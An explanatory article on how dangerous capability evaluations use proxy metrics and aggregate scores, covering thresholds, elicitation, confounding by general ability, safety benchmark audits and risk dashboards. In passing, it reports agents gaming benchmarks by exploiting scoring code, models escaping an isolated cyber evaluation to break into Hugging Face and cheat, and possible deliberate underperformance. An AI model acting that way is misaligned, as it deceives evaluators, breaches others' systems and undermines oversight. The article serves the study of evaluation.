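# Causal proxy metrics and aggregate scores in dangerous capability evaluation

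## What does a dangerous capability evaluation measure?

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an artificial intelligence (AI) model can do, or help a person do, something that would cause severe harm. Evaluators concentrate on biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research. Developers run these tests before releasing a model and, for their strongest models, during training too. Independent research groups and government bodies, such as the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), also run their own. The results inform decisions about whether to release a model, to whom, and with what safeguards.

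Nobody can run the experiment that would settle the matter. An evaluator cannot release a pathogen, or shut down a power grid, to see whether the model was any help. Evaluators therefore measure something harmless and argue from it to the harm. The real-world event or ability they want to know about is the *target outcome*: a completed attack on a power company's control network, for instance. The quantity they measure in its place is a *proxy metric*, such as the share of capture-the-flag exercises that a model solves. (In these exercises the solver breaks into a deliberately vulnerable system to retrieve a hidden piece of text.)

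A *causal proxy* lies on the path to the target outcome, so changing it changes the outcome. Other proxies may rise and fall with the outcome without helping to produce it. If most attackers on the power company get into the office computers but fail to reach the control system from there, a model's success rate at that step is a causal proxy for completed attacks. An *aggregate measure* combines many tasks, skills or inputs into one number. For example, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) derives a single capability score for each model from its results on many benchmarks (standardised test sets), with the caveat that such scores may not fully represent real-world capabilities.

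### From a score to a decision

Most developers' safety frameworks have an if-then form. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) gives the example of a developer who promises extra security, deployment controls and monitoring if a model can meaningfully help novices create and deploy weapons of mass destruction. The condition is a *capability threshold*, a level of ability at which a developer or regulator requires further safeguards.

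Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI tracks a field of capability only if it can identify a causal pathway from the capability to severe harm and can build tests whose results closely follow the potential for that harm. Severe harm means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Each tracked field has a High threshold, which requires safeguards before release, and a Critical threshold, which requires them during development as well. In cybersecurity, a model reaches High if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling up attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. It reaches Critical if, among other possibilities, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human intervention.

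Neither threshold is a score, so someone has to judge whether a model's scores show that it has crossed one. OpenAI runs automated tests and sets an "indicative threshold" for each in advance. It reports the results to its Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee, which can conclude that the model has or has not crossed the capability threshold, or ask for deeper work such as laboratory studies or red-teaming by experts (deliberate attempts to misuse the model). The committee makes a recommendation to the company's leadership, which decides. The score is one piece of evidence in what OpenAI calls a "holistic judgment", which also depends on how sound the tests were.

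In August 2026, OpenAI concluded from preliminary tests that it could not rule out the Critical level for its upcoming model Astra, and paused any work on it that did not meet stricter security requirements (Help Net Security, *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). On 1 September, after further evaluations, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was the first model to meet the Critical threshold. Between the two announcements, OpenAI began to rewrite the framework (Constantin, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, 2026). Its models were approaching or crossing thresholds that largely date from 2023, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

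### From a score to a harm

Evaluators use a test score to infer the model's ability, then infer what a person or an autonomous agent would achieve with that ability, and then what harm would follow. Each of these three inferences has its own assumptions, and a mistake in any one of them invalidates the conclusion.

*A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) distinguishes competence, which is having a capability, from performance, which is displaying it successfully. A test records only performance. To infer competence from a score, the evaluator has to assume *construct validity*, meaning that the test measures what it claims to measure. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) traces the term, which comes from psychology, to a 1955 paper by Cronbach and Meehl. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) points out that HarmBench, a benchmark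 of harmful requests, tests "harmful refusal" only if models have one such trait and it drives their answers. Repeating a test does little to establish construct validity. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) notes that a benchmark can produce the same score each time and still cover too little of the ability in question.

The evaluator also has to assume that *elicitation* was adequate, meaning that the prompting, tools, training and computing budget brought out what the model can do. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes a case in which GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of the buffer overflow flaws (a common type of memory error) in a benchmark called CyberSecEval 2. When another team gave the same model better scaffolding, the software through which a model uses tools and organises its work, it exploited 71% of the flaws at the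 first attempt and all of them with several attempts. OpenAI therefore treats the result of any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model may do in use.

Scores can also be too high. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) describes agents that reach correct outputs by finding the benchmark's answers or exploiting the scoring code. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, relates OpenAI's account of a July 2026 case in which models escaped an isolated cyber evaluation and broke into Hugging Face's systems, where they obtained information that helped them cheat on the test. A score from such a run is invalid, but the break-in is still evidence of cyber ability, and probably better evidence than a score earned without cheating would have been.

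Some evaluators express ability in human working time. A model's *time horizon* is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. A model with a two-hour horizon at 50% completes half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours. According to CSIS, AISI reported in May 2026 that the length of cyber tasks that frontier models can complete on their own was doubling every few months. Even a long horizon only describes performance on test tasks, so the evaluator needs the same two assumptions to infer ability from it.

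**Ability to performance.** The next quantity that matters is *uplift*, the difference between what people achieve with access to the model and without it. In one study that CSIS cites, non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with non-experts who had only the internet. Producing a virus requires more than a written protocol, and a laboratory trial with 153 participants and models from mid-2025 found no significant effect on whether participants completed the multistage work. When the model acts alone, there is no user to measure, so the question is whether it can complete the whole task unaided. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* warns that one localised kind of failure can severely limit an agent's practical use even while its overall score rises.

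Trials with people are slow, and statistical predictions could replace some of them. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) proposes predicting uplift from a weighted sum of benchmark scores, with weights fitted to earlier human trials. New trials would be kept for spot checks and for cases where the predicted uplift passes a set limit. Such a formula could predict well even if none of its benchmarks were a causal proxy for uplift, but it would then be liable to fail when developers raise the benchmark scores in ways that don't increase uplift.

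**Performance to harm.** Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, break a risk into four factors. For a single type of attack, the expected harm in a year is roughly

*harm = actors × attempts per actor × chance that an attempt succeeds × damage per success*.

A capability test bears mainly on the third factor, although a cheap, capable model may also attract more attackers and let each try more often. Murray and colleagues object that developers' frameworks set thresholds for capabilities but not for risks. That is a fair description, and risk can change while the model stays the same if the number of attackers, their choice of targets or the defences change.

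The last link also needs a baseline. *Marginal risk* is the risk that a model adds to what an actor could already do with existing tools, so a model that explains a well-documented attack adds almost none if a search engine finds the same explanation. The choice of baseline is contentious because it can change the result. OpenAI's High threshold for biology compares a novice who has the model with a novice who has unlimited access to the tools of 2021. CSIS asks what the model adds to the tools an actor has now. Once a comparable model is free to download, the first comparison may show a large effect and the second hardly any. A fixed baseline keeps the standard from rising as each new generation of models joins the existing tools. A current baseline better suits the narrower question of what one more release would change.

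### Ruling danger out and ruling danger in

Until recently, developers mostly used these tests to argue that a model was too weak to be dangerous. *Safety Cases* (2024) gives the standard form of this "inability argument". A red team works out how someone could cause a given harm, then designs proxy tasks such that a model unable to do them could not carry out those plans either. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl et al., 2024) applies this form to cyberattacks. It starts from *threat models*, which describe who attacks whom, the steps they take, and what each step requires. It then uses the threat models that require the least skill, on the grounds that a model that can't help with the easiest attacks is unlikely to help with harder ones. Each step from a broad claim to a testable one depends on a further claim that needs support, for instance that a set of capture-the-flag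 tasks is representative of real vulnerability discovery.

Failing a proxy task rules out a dangerous capability only if the proxy is *necessary*, meaning that every model that can do the dangerous task can also do the proxy. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) point out in *Declare and Justify* that a single unforeseen route to the dangerous outcome invalidates this inference. Suppose a model fails a test of whether it can exploit a flaw in a company's login server. If it can talk an employee into giving up a password, it doesn't need the exploit, so its failure on the test is not evidence of safety.

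Barnett and Thiergart think evaluators can potentially justify ruling out such routes when the threat is misuse by people. The evaluators have to understand the routes to harm as well as the attackers do, which is demanding but gives them a definite standard to meet. They can also give themselves advantages, such as using a version of the model without safety training. When a system acts on its own, there is no human attacker whose understanding they can try to match. The system may find routes that people do not, work in ways that never use the tested skill, or deliberately underperform. Barnett and Thiergart see no clear way to justify ruling out such routes in this case.

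The contrast is right in principle, but it is less reassuring about misuse than it sounds. The same two researchers consider it extremely likely that current evaluations miss important routes, and if the model's weights leak or the developer publishes them, attackers are in much the same position as evaluators. The two cases also overlap more as models become more autonomous. A criminal who gives an agent a goal and lets it find the means is misusing it, but the evaluator has to anticipate the agent's routes as well as the criminal's. Goemans and colleagues accept that nobody can list novel AI-enabled attacks in advance, so for these they rely on monitoring after release and a commitment to revise the safety case.

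Ruling danger *in* requires instead that success on the proxy be close to *sufficient* for the dangerous task, so that few models pass without being able to do the real task. When a model solves a capture-the-flag exercise, for example, we still don't know how much of that skill carries over to a defended network. A nearly sufficient test has to include the hard parts of the real task, which makes it expensive and sometimes unsafe to run.

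An invented example shows that one test can serve one of the two purposes much better than the other. Suppose evaluators think there is a 20% chance that a model can do the dangerous task. They use an easy proxy that 95% of capable models and half of incapable ones would pass. A failure lowers the chance to about 2%, but a pass raises it only to 32%. If only 70% of capable models pass, because of weak elicitation or other routes to the dangerous task, a failure lowers the chance only to 13%. OpenAI asks for evaluations with "high precision and high recall", which correspond to the two requirements. Recall is the share of capable models that pass, and precision is the share of passing models that are capable.

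When a model passes an easy proxy test, its developer can't rule the danger out but also lacks good grounds for concluding that it is present. Bengio and colleagues report that several developers were in this position in 2025 and applied heightened safeguards as a precaution. OpenAI was in the same position with Astra in August 2026, and gathered more evidence before concluding that the danger was present.

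Forecasting the abilities of future models requires further assumptions. Developers look for precursor abilities, simpler skills that they expect to appear before the dangerous one, and plan to stop or add precautions when they see them. This works only if a model can't gain the dangerous ability without the precursor, and if the precursor appears early enough for a scheduled test to catch it first. According to Barnett and Thiergart, nobody can currently establish either condition rigorously.

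### Four steps, one average

Suppose a harm requires success at four steps, and evaluators have measured two models on each step. Model A is very good at three steps and poor at the fourth, while model B is fairly good at all four. The last two rows of the table show two ways of improving model A.

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Average | Whole chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.073 |
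| Model B | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.240 |
| A, easy steps perfected | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.775 | 0.10 |
| A, weak step improved | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.775 | 0.29 |

The average adds the four rates and divides by four, whereas the chance of completing the chain is their product. A and B have the same average, but B completes the chain more than three times as often. Both improvements to A raise its average to 0.775, but perfecting the three easy steps raises its chance of completing the chain from 0.073 to only 0.10, while raising the weak step to 0.4 brings it to 0.29. Starting from model A, a small gain on step 4 raises that chance nine times as much as an equal gain on step 1, because the gain on step 4 is multiplied by 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 and the gain on step 1 by 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1. The average gives the two gains equal weight. Step 4 is A's *bottleneck*, the step that limits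 whether the whole chain succeeds or how many resources it takes. Evaluators have methods for finding such steps in real threat models.

The arithmetic depends on three assumptions that are unreliable in practice: the steps are independent, the attacker gets one try at each, and there is no other route.

Steps are independent if success at one doesn't change the probability of success at the next. A badly defended target probably makes every step easier, so successes tend to occur together. If they coincide as much as possible, the chain's success rate equals that of its weakest step, which is 0.1 for A and 0.7 for B. Dependence can also hurt the attacker's chances. For example, a noisy break-in at step 1 could alert the defenders, and either model's success rate on the chain could then fall as low as zero. Under any form of dependence, A's rate cannot exceed 0.1 without a retry or another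 route.

Retries help a great deal when they take little time and material. With three independent tries at each step, A completes the chain 27% of the time and B 90%. With ten tries, A reaches 65% and B is almost certain to succeed. These figures overstate the effect if the model fails for the same reason every time, for example because it lacks some necessary knowledge. An attacker can often rerun software in seconds, but a failed laboratory culture may use up weeks and scarce materials, which limits retries.

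B is the more dangerous model in the hands of a novice who needs help with every step, but other routes can reverse the ranking. If a user is already expert at step 4, or can pay someone to do it, we can count that step as certain. Success then depends on the first three steps, and A succeeds 73% of the time against 34% for B. CSIS makes the same point by comparing the process to a ladder. A state, a laboratory or a trained expert already has some of the rungs, and the model matters for the missing ones.

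## When does an aggregate score mislead about danger?

The two models in the four-step example had the same average score, but one completed the chain three times as often. An aggregate misleads like this when the danger changes because of something the aggregate gives little or no weight. How likely this is depends on what the aggregate includes and how strongly different skills correlate across models.

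### Training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (floating-point operations, or FLOP) used to train a model. For language models, a common approximation is six operations per parameter (an adjustable number in the network) per token (a word or part of a word) of training text. Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes about 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and training one with 70 billion parameters on the same text takes about 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

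The European Union's AI Act (2024) sets a legal threshold that falls between these two models. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has "high-impact capabilities" and therefore poses systemic risk. The provider must then evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing, and assess and reduce the risks. The provider can contest the presumption, and the European Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

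Training compute is easy to defend as a trigger for closer testing. A developer can estimate it before training starts, and a model can't raise or lower it by memorising answers or underperforming. Compute also predicts broad ability. A model's error in predicting text falls smoothly as developers increase parameters, data and compute in the right proportions.

Training compute is an incomplete measure of danger because it counts only the operations used to train a model. The figure is the same whether the model trained on novels or virology papers. It doesn't reflect better training methods, or the tools and computing time a user gives the model later, such as the scaffolding that sharply raised GPT-4 Turbo's score on memory flaws. A fixed compute threshold also becomes outdated as more models cross it each year and more efficient training lets some models below it match older ones above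 it. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, an Oxford master's thesis published in February 2026, training compute has grown tenfold about every 1.2 years since 2017.

The thesis also indicates that a single input predicts some skills much better than others. It fits scores on 19 reasoning tasks to each model's parameter count, which accounts for 52% of the variation on the best-predicted task and 12% on the worst. Compute might predict somewhat better, since parameter count ignores the amount of training text, but an evaluator still couldn't assume that a dangerous skill is one of the well-predicted ones.

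### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index starts from what models achieve. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, calculates it by the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. The method assumes that

*expected score = σ(slope × (model's capability − benchmark's difficulty))*,

where σ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. A fitting procedure finds the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce the known scores. With a slope of 1, a model scores 50% on a benchmark whose difficulty equals its capability, 73% on one that is a unit easier, and 88% on one that is two units easier.

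This is much better than a plain average. Epoch can compare two models that were never run on the same benchmark, if other models and benchmarks connect them. When the best models get nearly full marks on an old benchmark, Epoch can switch to harder ones without breaking the series.

The method gives each model only one capability number, so two models with the same number have the same expected score on every benchmark. A real model may be better at chemistry than its number implies and worse at programming, but the method treats both differences as error. Suppose a developer trains a model intensively on laboratory troubleshooting. If none of the benchmarks tests that skill, the index doesn't change. If one of forty benchmarks does, the index rises slightly, and a reader can't distinguish the rise from a small improvement at everything.

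### Why almost any test correlates with almost any danger

Single-number indices work as well as they do because models that are good at one task tend to be good at others. The thesis measured this with rank correlations, which run from 1 (two tasks rank the models in the same order) through 0 (no relation) to −1 (the opposite order). Across its 19 tasks, correlations between pairs of tasks averaged 0.64 and ranged from 0.11 to 0.93. Psychologists have long found the same pattern in human test results, and call the shared component the *general factor*.

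In the thesis's simplest statistical model, one factor explains 72% of the variance that the tasks have in common. This factor partly reflects model size, since parameter count accounts for about 47% of the differences between models on it. But the tasks still have an average correlation of 0.48 after the effect of size is removed from each one.

The thesis proposes a "structured capabilities model" to separate size from ability. In this model, size influences several underlying capabilities, which produce the scores with some measurement error. Instead of a single dominant factor, the model finds three, which explain 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variance. The thesis attributes much of its model's advantage to separating size from ability. But in its own comparison, a version that ignores size gives almost the same split (41%, 37% and 14%) once the scores are transformed to stretch differences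 near 0% and 100%, so separating out size may not be what splits the factor. All three factors also still correlate with size. On tasks held out of the fit, the structured model has an average squared error of 1.16, against 1.47 for an older method, but the difference is not statistically significant. Predicting from size alone gives a much larger error, 3.56, so scores on other tasks carry information that size does not.

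The general factor produces correlations even between skills that have no direct connection, which makes a correlation hard to interpret. Suppose that general ability correlates at 0.8 with both a poetry test and skill in troubleshooting virus cultures, and that nothing else connects the two. In a linear model, the poetry test and the virology skill will then correlate at 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. An evaluator could use the poetry test to predict biological danger, and would often be right as long as models differed mainly in general ability. But training a model on sonnets would raise its poetry score without raising its virology skill, and the poetry test would not detect the virology skill a model gained from training on laboratory notebooks.

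This is *confounding*, where a common cause drives both quantities, so their correlation is no evidence that either drives the other. General ability may well be a cause of danger, which is why an index of it is worth having. The poetry score is only a symptom of general ability, so improving that score alone doesn't change the danger.

A partial correlation removes the part of a correlation that general ability explains. If *r* is the correlation between a test and a dangerous skill, and *a* and *b* are their correlations with general ability, then

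*partial correlation = (r − ab) / √((1 − a²)(1 − b²))*.

When *a* and *b are both 0.8, an observed correlation of 0.64 falls to zero after controlling for general ability, and one of 0.75 falls to about 0.31. Even that 0.31 could come from another common cause, such as a developer training all its models on a lot of biology. The calculation also requires a good measure of general ability, because a poor one leaves some of the confounding in place.

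Scores on tests of hazardous knowledge can also mislead. In *FUSE*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave 12 commercial models 3,773 multiple-choice questions in biology and chemistry. Only 304 questions concerned specific hazards, and the rest tested ordinary science. The ranking of models on those 304 questions correlated at 0.93 with the ranking on the whole set. Evaluators who want only a rough ranking may therefore not need to write hazardous questions. But the ranking also gives little evidence that the hazardous questions measure anything beyond general scientific knowledge.

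Two criteria from the social sciences, set out by Campbell and Fiske in 1959, help show what a test measures. A test has *convergent validity* if its results correlate strongly with those of other tests of the same thing, and *discriminant validity* if they correlate less strongly with those of tests of different things. A test of laboratory troubleshooting should correlate strongly with another such test, and less strongly with a mathematics exam. If it correlates equally well with both, it may be another measure of general ability. Campbell and Fiske also checked whether tests agree merely because they share a method, such as multiple choice.

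### What happened when people checked safety benchmarks

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) brought the problem to wide attention in *Safetywashing*. They compared model rankings on safety benchmarks with a general capability score and found strong correlations for many of the benchmarks. A developer could therefore build a bigger model, see its "safety" score rise, and announce progress on safety without having worked on it. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* describes safetywashing as relabelling raw performance gains as safety progress.

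Later audits found more mixed results. Wang, Han and colleagues (July 2026) asked in *Safety, or Just Capability?* whether a developer choosing a model for an agent could substitute one safety benchmark for another. They ran four benchmarks on up to 22 models, and three had results for the same 18 models. In R-Judge, a model decides whether records of an agent's actions are unsafe. InjecAgent tests whether an agent obeys malicious instructions planted in the material it reads, and AgentHarm tests whether it carries out harmful tasks.

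The three benchmarks ranked the 18 models differently, and the median correlation between benchmarks was only 0.22. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, had the best AgentHarm score. It was also the worst at recognising harmless records on R-Judge, flagging 96% of them as unsafe. Its AgentHarm score may partly reflect incompetence, because the benchmark counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe. An evaluator who wants to know whether a model will refuse needs to separate refusals from failed attempts.

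The scoring rule can matter as much as the questions. R-Judge reports F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, for the label "unsafe". Of its 571 records, 52.7% are unsafe, so a program that always answers "unsafe" has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.527, which gives an F1 of 0.690. Five of the 21 models with valid results scored lower, between 0.30 and 0.57, although all five distinguished safe records from unsafe ones to some extent. Balanced accuracy, which averages the success rates on safe and unsafe records, gives this program 0.5, the same as random guessing.

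The choice of scoring rule also changes whether R-Judge looks like a capability test. F1 correlated at 0.76 with MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, but the share of harmless records that a model correctly recognised as harmless correlated at only 0.16. Someone repeating the *Safetywashing* analysis on R-Judge could find strong confounding or almost none, depending on which of these scores they used.

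Wang and colleagues note that the benchmarks test different behaviours, so their disagreement doesn't make any of them invalid. When two tests did cover similar behaviour, they agreed. After adjustment for knowledge, AgentHarm correlated at 0.72 with a separate test of whether models comply with harmful requests under jailbreaks (prompts designed to defeat a model's safeguards). The interval around that figure is wide, from 0.17 to 0.97, because the sample was only 19 models from eight developers. An earlier comparison of seven models had shown an apparent trade-off between R-Judge and AgentHarm, with a correlation of −0.64, but with 18 models the correlation was 0.02. A quarter of random groups of seven from the same 18 gave a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction, so a correlation across seven models is weak evidence for any link between a test and a danger.

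In September, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) published a much broader audit, *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 17 presented as tests of capabilities and 39 as tests of aspects of safety, and grouped the benchmarks by the concept each is supposed to measure. After dropping four on which the models' scores barely differed and four with formatting problems, they compared correlations within and between groups for the remaining 48.

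Capability benchmarks correlated with each other even when they claimed to measure different abilities. Tests of reasoning, for example, correlated with tests of knowledge about as strongly as with each other. But safety benchmarks that claim to measure the same thing, such as refusal or bias, often correlated weakly or not at all. In some groups, including ethics and privacy, the benchmarks correlated more strongly with capability tests than with each other. Scores for privacy and unsafe behaviour had a strong negative correlation with capability, so the more capable models did worse. An average of these scores and others that rise with capability could stay flat because the two trends cancel.

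The study repeated the comparison on individual questions. For each pair of benchmarks, it tested whether one underlying trait per model predicted held-out answers as well as two separate traits. Two traits improved the prediction by only 0.011 for reasoning and knowledge, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For refusal and over-refusal (turning down harmless requests), the improvement was 0.062, the largest for any pair of concepts. Over-refusal benchmarks are meant to catch models that look safe because they refuse too much, and here they measure something different from refusal benchmarks.

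Shared method was a serious problem. In a joint analysis, a shared score format had twice the estimated effect of a shared concept on how alike two benchmarks were (0.275 against 0.138). When the researchers compared benchmarks only by whether a language model had graded the answers, the effect of concept disappeared. The best-known case of mislabelling is BBQ, a bias benchmark whose accuracy score correlated more strongly with reasoning tests than with other bias tests. Its questions describe ambiguous situations in which the right answer is that nobody can tell, and a model can answer wrongly through prejudice or poor reading.

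Desai and colleagues acknowledge that they did not remove general ability before making these comparisons. Reasoning and knowledge may be distinct skills that look alike in the data because general ability obscures the difference. The concept labels are also broad, so two "bias" tests may disagree because they concern different kinds of bias. The study therefore does not establish that the capability tests are interchangeable, but it does show that their correlations can't identify which of them, if any, measures a particular skill. This limit also applies to tests of dangerous capabilities.

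### Merging the numbers or keeping them apart

Tests can be worth combining even when their results don't agree closely. Doctors add up five signs, including heart rate and breathing, to get a newborn's Apgar score, and the total can be useful even if the signs don't correlate. But anyone who combines weakly related quantities has to choose how to weight them, and two projects from September 2026 chose very differently.

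Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026), in *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*, built a public dashboard called the Systemic Risk Index. It uses 1,188 questions from 19 benchmarks, grouped under weapons of mass destruction, cyber offence, harmful manipulation and loss of control. For each question, the researchers vary the wording and framing in several ways and also place the request in a simulated workplace. They score the answers of 18 models to these versions from 0 to 100, with higher scores for safer behaviour. The dashboard can then blend the safety score *s* with a general capability index *c*, from the company Artificial Analysis, by a weighted geometric mean:

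*score = s^(1 − w) × (100 − c)^w*.

The user sets the weight *w* with a slider that runs from 0, where only behaviour counts, to 1, where only lack of capability counts. In an invented example, one model has a safety score of 90 and a capability score of 50, and another has 72 and 10. The first model leads by 90 to 72 at *w* = 0, the order flips at about 0.28, and the second leads by 80 to 67 at 0.5.

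The right weight depends on the threat model, which the slider cannot supply. If attackers can download a model and remove its safeguards, its refusals offer little protection and capability should count for more. Behaviour matters more if they can reach the model only through a well-monitored service. Because *c* is a general index, it also has the weakness of the Epoch index. A model that suddenly became good at one dangerous task could keep almost the same *c*, and the same *s* if it went on refusing the test questions.

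The dashboard is more useful where it lets people see the results behind an average. A second switch replaces the average over all versions of a question with the model's worst result on each question. Scores then fall by 14 to 37 points. Some fall is inevitable, because the lowest of several results can't exceed their average, and a human reviewer judged that 17% of a sample of rewritten questions no longer tested the original harm. These reasons don't explain the differences between models as easily. Gemma 4 31B and Llama 3.1 8B both average 72, but their worst-case scores are 50 and 36, which matters when an attacker can rephrase a request until it works.

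In a survey of 21 people who tried the dashboard, 20 said they understood what the score represented, but only 10 said they understood what it did not represent.

Jin and colleagues' framework, FUSE, follows a chatbot user with some scientific education and bad intentions through three stages. They report each stage separately and decline to produce an overall score. Knowledge measures how well the model answers multiple-choice questions. Defence measures how well it resists a persistent automated attacker over a five-turn conversation. Harm consists of two numbers: how often the model withholds an answer to a hazardous question, and how usable its answers are when it gives them.

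They argue that each of the three entries misleads by itself. A knowledgeable model may refuse, a model that refuses nearly everything may still give one excellent answer, and the severity of a model's answers means little unless the reader knows how often it answers. They also argue that adding the entries would be meaningless because their units are incompatible, but this argument is weaker because the entries can always be rescaled. The correlations between entries were moderate, from 0.33 to 0.56. With only 12 models, these figures are too imprecise to show that the entries are independent, and the researchers claim only that they are not redundant.

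Even so, they publish a single score beside the profile, expected harm, which is the share of questions answered multiplied by the severity of the answers. This score doesn't show how much of the harm comes from each factor. GPT-3.5-Turbo and DeepSeek-V4-Pro have nearly the same expected harm, at 69.6 and 69.0, but GPT-3.5-Turbo answers every question with milder content. DeepSeek-V4-Pro withholds 10.5% of its answers and gives more dangerous ones otherwise, so a persistent attacker would probably prefer it.

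A separate score for each stage can still mislead. Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek-V3 have almost equal knowledge, but their defence scores are 89.9 and 60.2. Much of Opus 4's score comes from turns in which the service returned nothing, probably because a filter outside the model blocked the reply. FUSE counts these empty replies as refusals, but the filter would not stop someone who stole the model's weights. In the 76 test conversations where Opus 4 gave a visible reply at every turn, its defence score was 69.4. These conversations may not be typical of the full set of 298, but the gap between the two models' safety training could be far smaller than the gap between their headline scores. The scores are also better for ranking than for absolute judgements, because the automated judge's marks were 18 to 24 points above those of three human experts.

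FUSE comes closer than the dashboard to measuring causal proxies, since each entry belongs to a stage on one path to misuse. But it covers only that path, and its threat model leaves out attackers with a laboratory and agents that act on their own, so a reassuring profile does not rule out danger from either.

### When a general score is good enough

Aggregate scores are easy to obtain, and often they already exist. They are also stable. On a test of 1,000 questions, chance typically moves a score near 50% by less than two points, and a developer who trains a model on the answer to one question gains a tenth of a point. But errors that affect every question don't average out, and the effect of score format suggests that such errors are common.

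AI developers use aggregate scores mainly to compare models. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report by the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, calls this a *relative capability assessment*. If a new model is less capable than one the developer has already judged safe without safeguards, the developer infers that the new model is acceptably safe too. If it is about as capable as a model that needed safeguards, the same safeguards should be enough. For these comparisons, the Forum recommends tests that correlate strongly with broad capabilities, such as mathematics and general problem-solving, because they let a developer draw conclusions about high-risk fields without testing each one exhaustively.

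To show that a new model is weaker across the board than one already judged safe, an evaluator wants a test on which weakness in any area is likely to show up. This looks like the opposite of discriminant validity, but it suits the purpose. The inference that the new model is also safe holds when the earlier judgment was sound and still applies, both models had comparable elicitation, the new model scores well below the old one, and nothing in its training has changed the usual relation between general and dangerous ability.

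A rough calculation illustrates how much the last two conditions matter. It assumes that general ability and a dangerous skill correlate at 0.8, that both follow a bell curve, and that the older model's dangerous skill is typical for its general ability. A new model that is two standard deviations weaker in general ability then has a 0.4% chance of exceeding the older one in the dangerous skill. The chance is 9% if the new model is one standard deviation weaker, and 37% if it is a quarter of a standard deviation weaker. If specialised training raises the dangerous skill of the model that is one standard deviation weaker by one standard deviation, but leaves its general ability and general score unchanged, its chance rises from 9% to 63%.

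The Frontier Model Forum accepts modest gains over the older model without deeper tests when the model is far from a danger threshold, because even a large measurement error would leave it well below the threshold. It advises more thorough assessment near a threshold, where a small gain on a benchmark may correspond to a meaningful step towards the danger. Many developers also decide in advance what rise in performance or length of time will trigger such an assessment, however distant the threshold seems.

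To catch narrow jumps, the Forum asks domain experts to look for models that match older ones on general tests but have improved in an area relevant to a threat. A new kind of input or output can also produce a narrow jump. The Forum says a new ability that could help someone at the laboratory bench could warrant thorough testing even when the model scores below the frontier on general benchmarks. Basic computer use or a longer memory for text may need no extra tests, despite their commercial value, if they don't meaningfully expand what an attacker can already do. An evaluator can't make that distinction from the general score and has to know which steps are holding attackers back.

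## How do evaluators find the quantity that drives a risk?

Evaluators start by naming a harm and the people who might cause it. They break the path to that harm into steps and estimate how hard each step is without AI. Then they identify the steps that hold attackers back and choose something to measure for each.

*What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) applies this procedure to one example. An official must decide whether to allow the deployment of an AI system that might enable software developers with no security training to attack critical infrastructure. This risk is too broad to test, but the official cares only about the coming year and one jurisdiction, and mainly fears insiders, meaning developers who already work for the infrastructure operators.

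The insiders can already program, so the official would learn little from a test of general programming skill. They also know the target and work inside its network, so skill at researching a target from outside hardly matters. But they probably lack the ability to get from one machine to others on the network without setting off alarms, which security specialists call *lateral movement*. Gekker and colleagues choose to test this capability. Their example of a threshold is that the system can write code that moves through the network and does damage, such as wiping a server, in 10% of attempts. The evaluators could run those attempts against the security products that operators have to use.

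If the official feared outsiders instead, research on the target would go back on the list. CSIS defines a capability as dangerous when it materially weakens a constraint on a credible path to harm, so which capabilities count as dangerous also depends on the threat being considered.

Besides bottlenecks, Gekker and colleagues look for capabilities that handle the hardest part of the work or let an attacker operate on a much larger scale. Scale is easy to overlook. A skilled fraudster can already write a convincing email, so writing one is not a bottleneck for him, but he can defraud more people with a model that writes ten thousand, each tailored to its recipient.

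An evaluator who has found the right capability can still choose a bad test of it. Several cyber evaluations have used challenges from CSAW, a capture-the-flag competition, but some of its challenges are general computer science. One involves searching a maze, and solving it shows little about a model's ability to attack anything. Some evaluators also rate a challenge's difficulty by how long the fastest human team took, which can mislead because a team may understand a code-breaking challenge at once and then wait hours while a program tries every key.

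The scoring rule should also follow from the threat model. If the worry is an agent acting alone, only a complete solution counts. The average success rate on sub-tasks is more informative when the worry is a person who needs help with parts of the job.

### Bottleneck tests and simulated attacks

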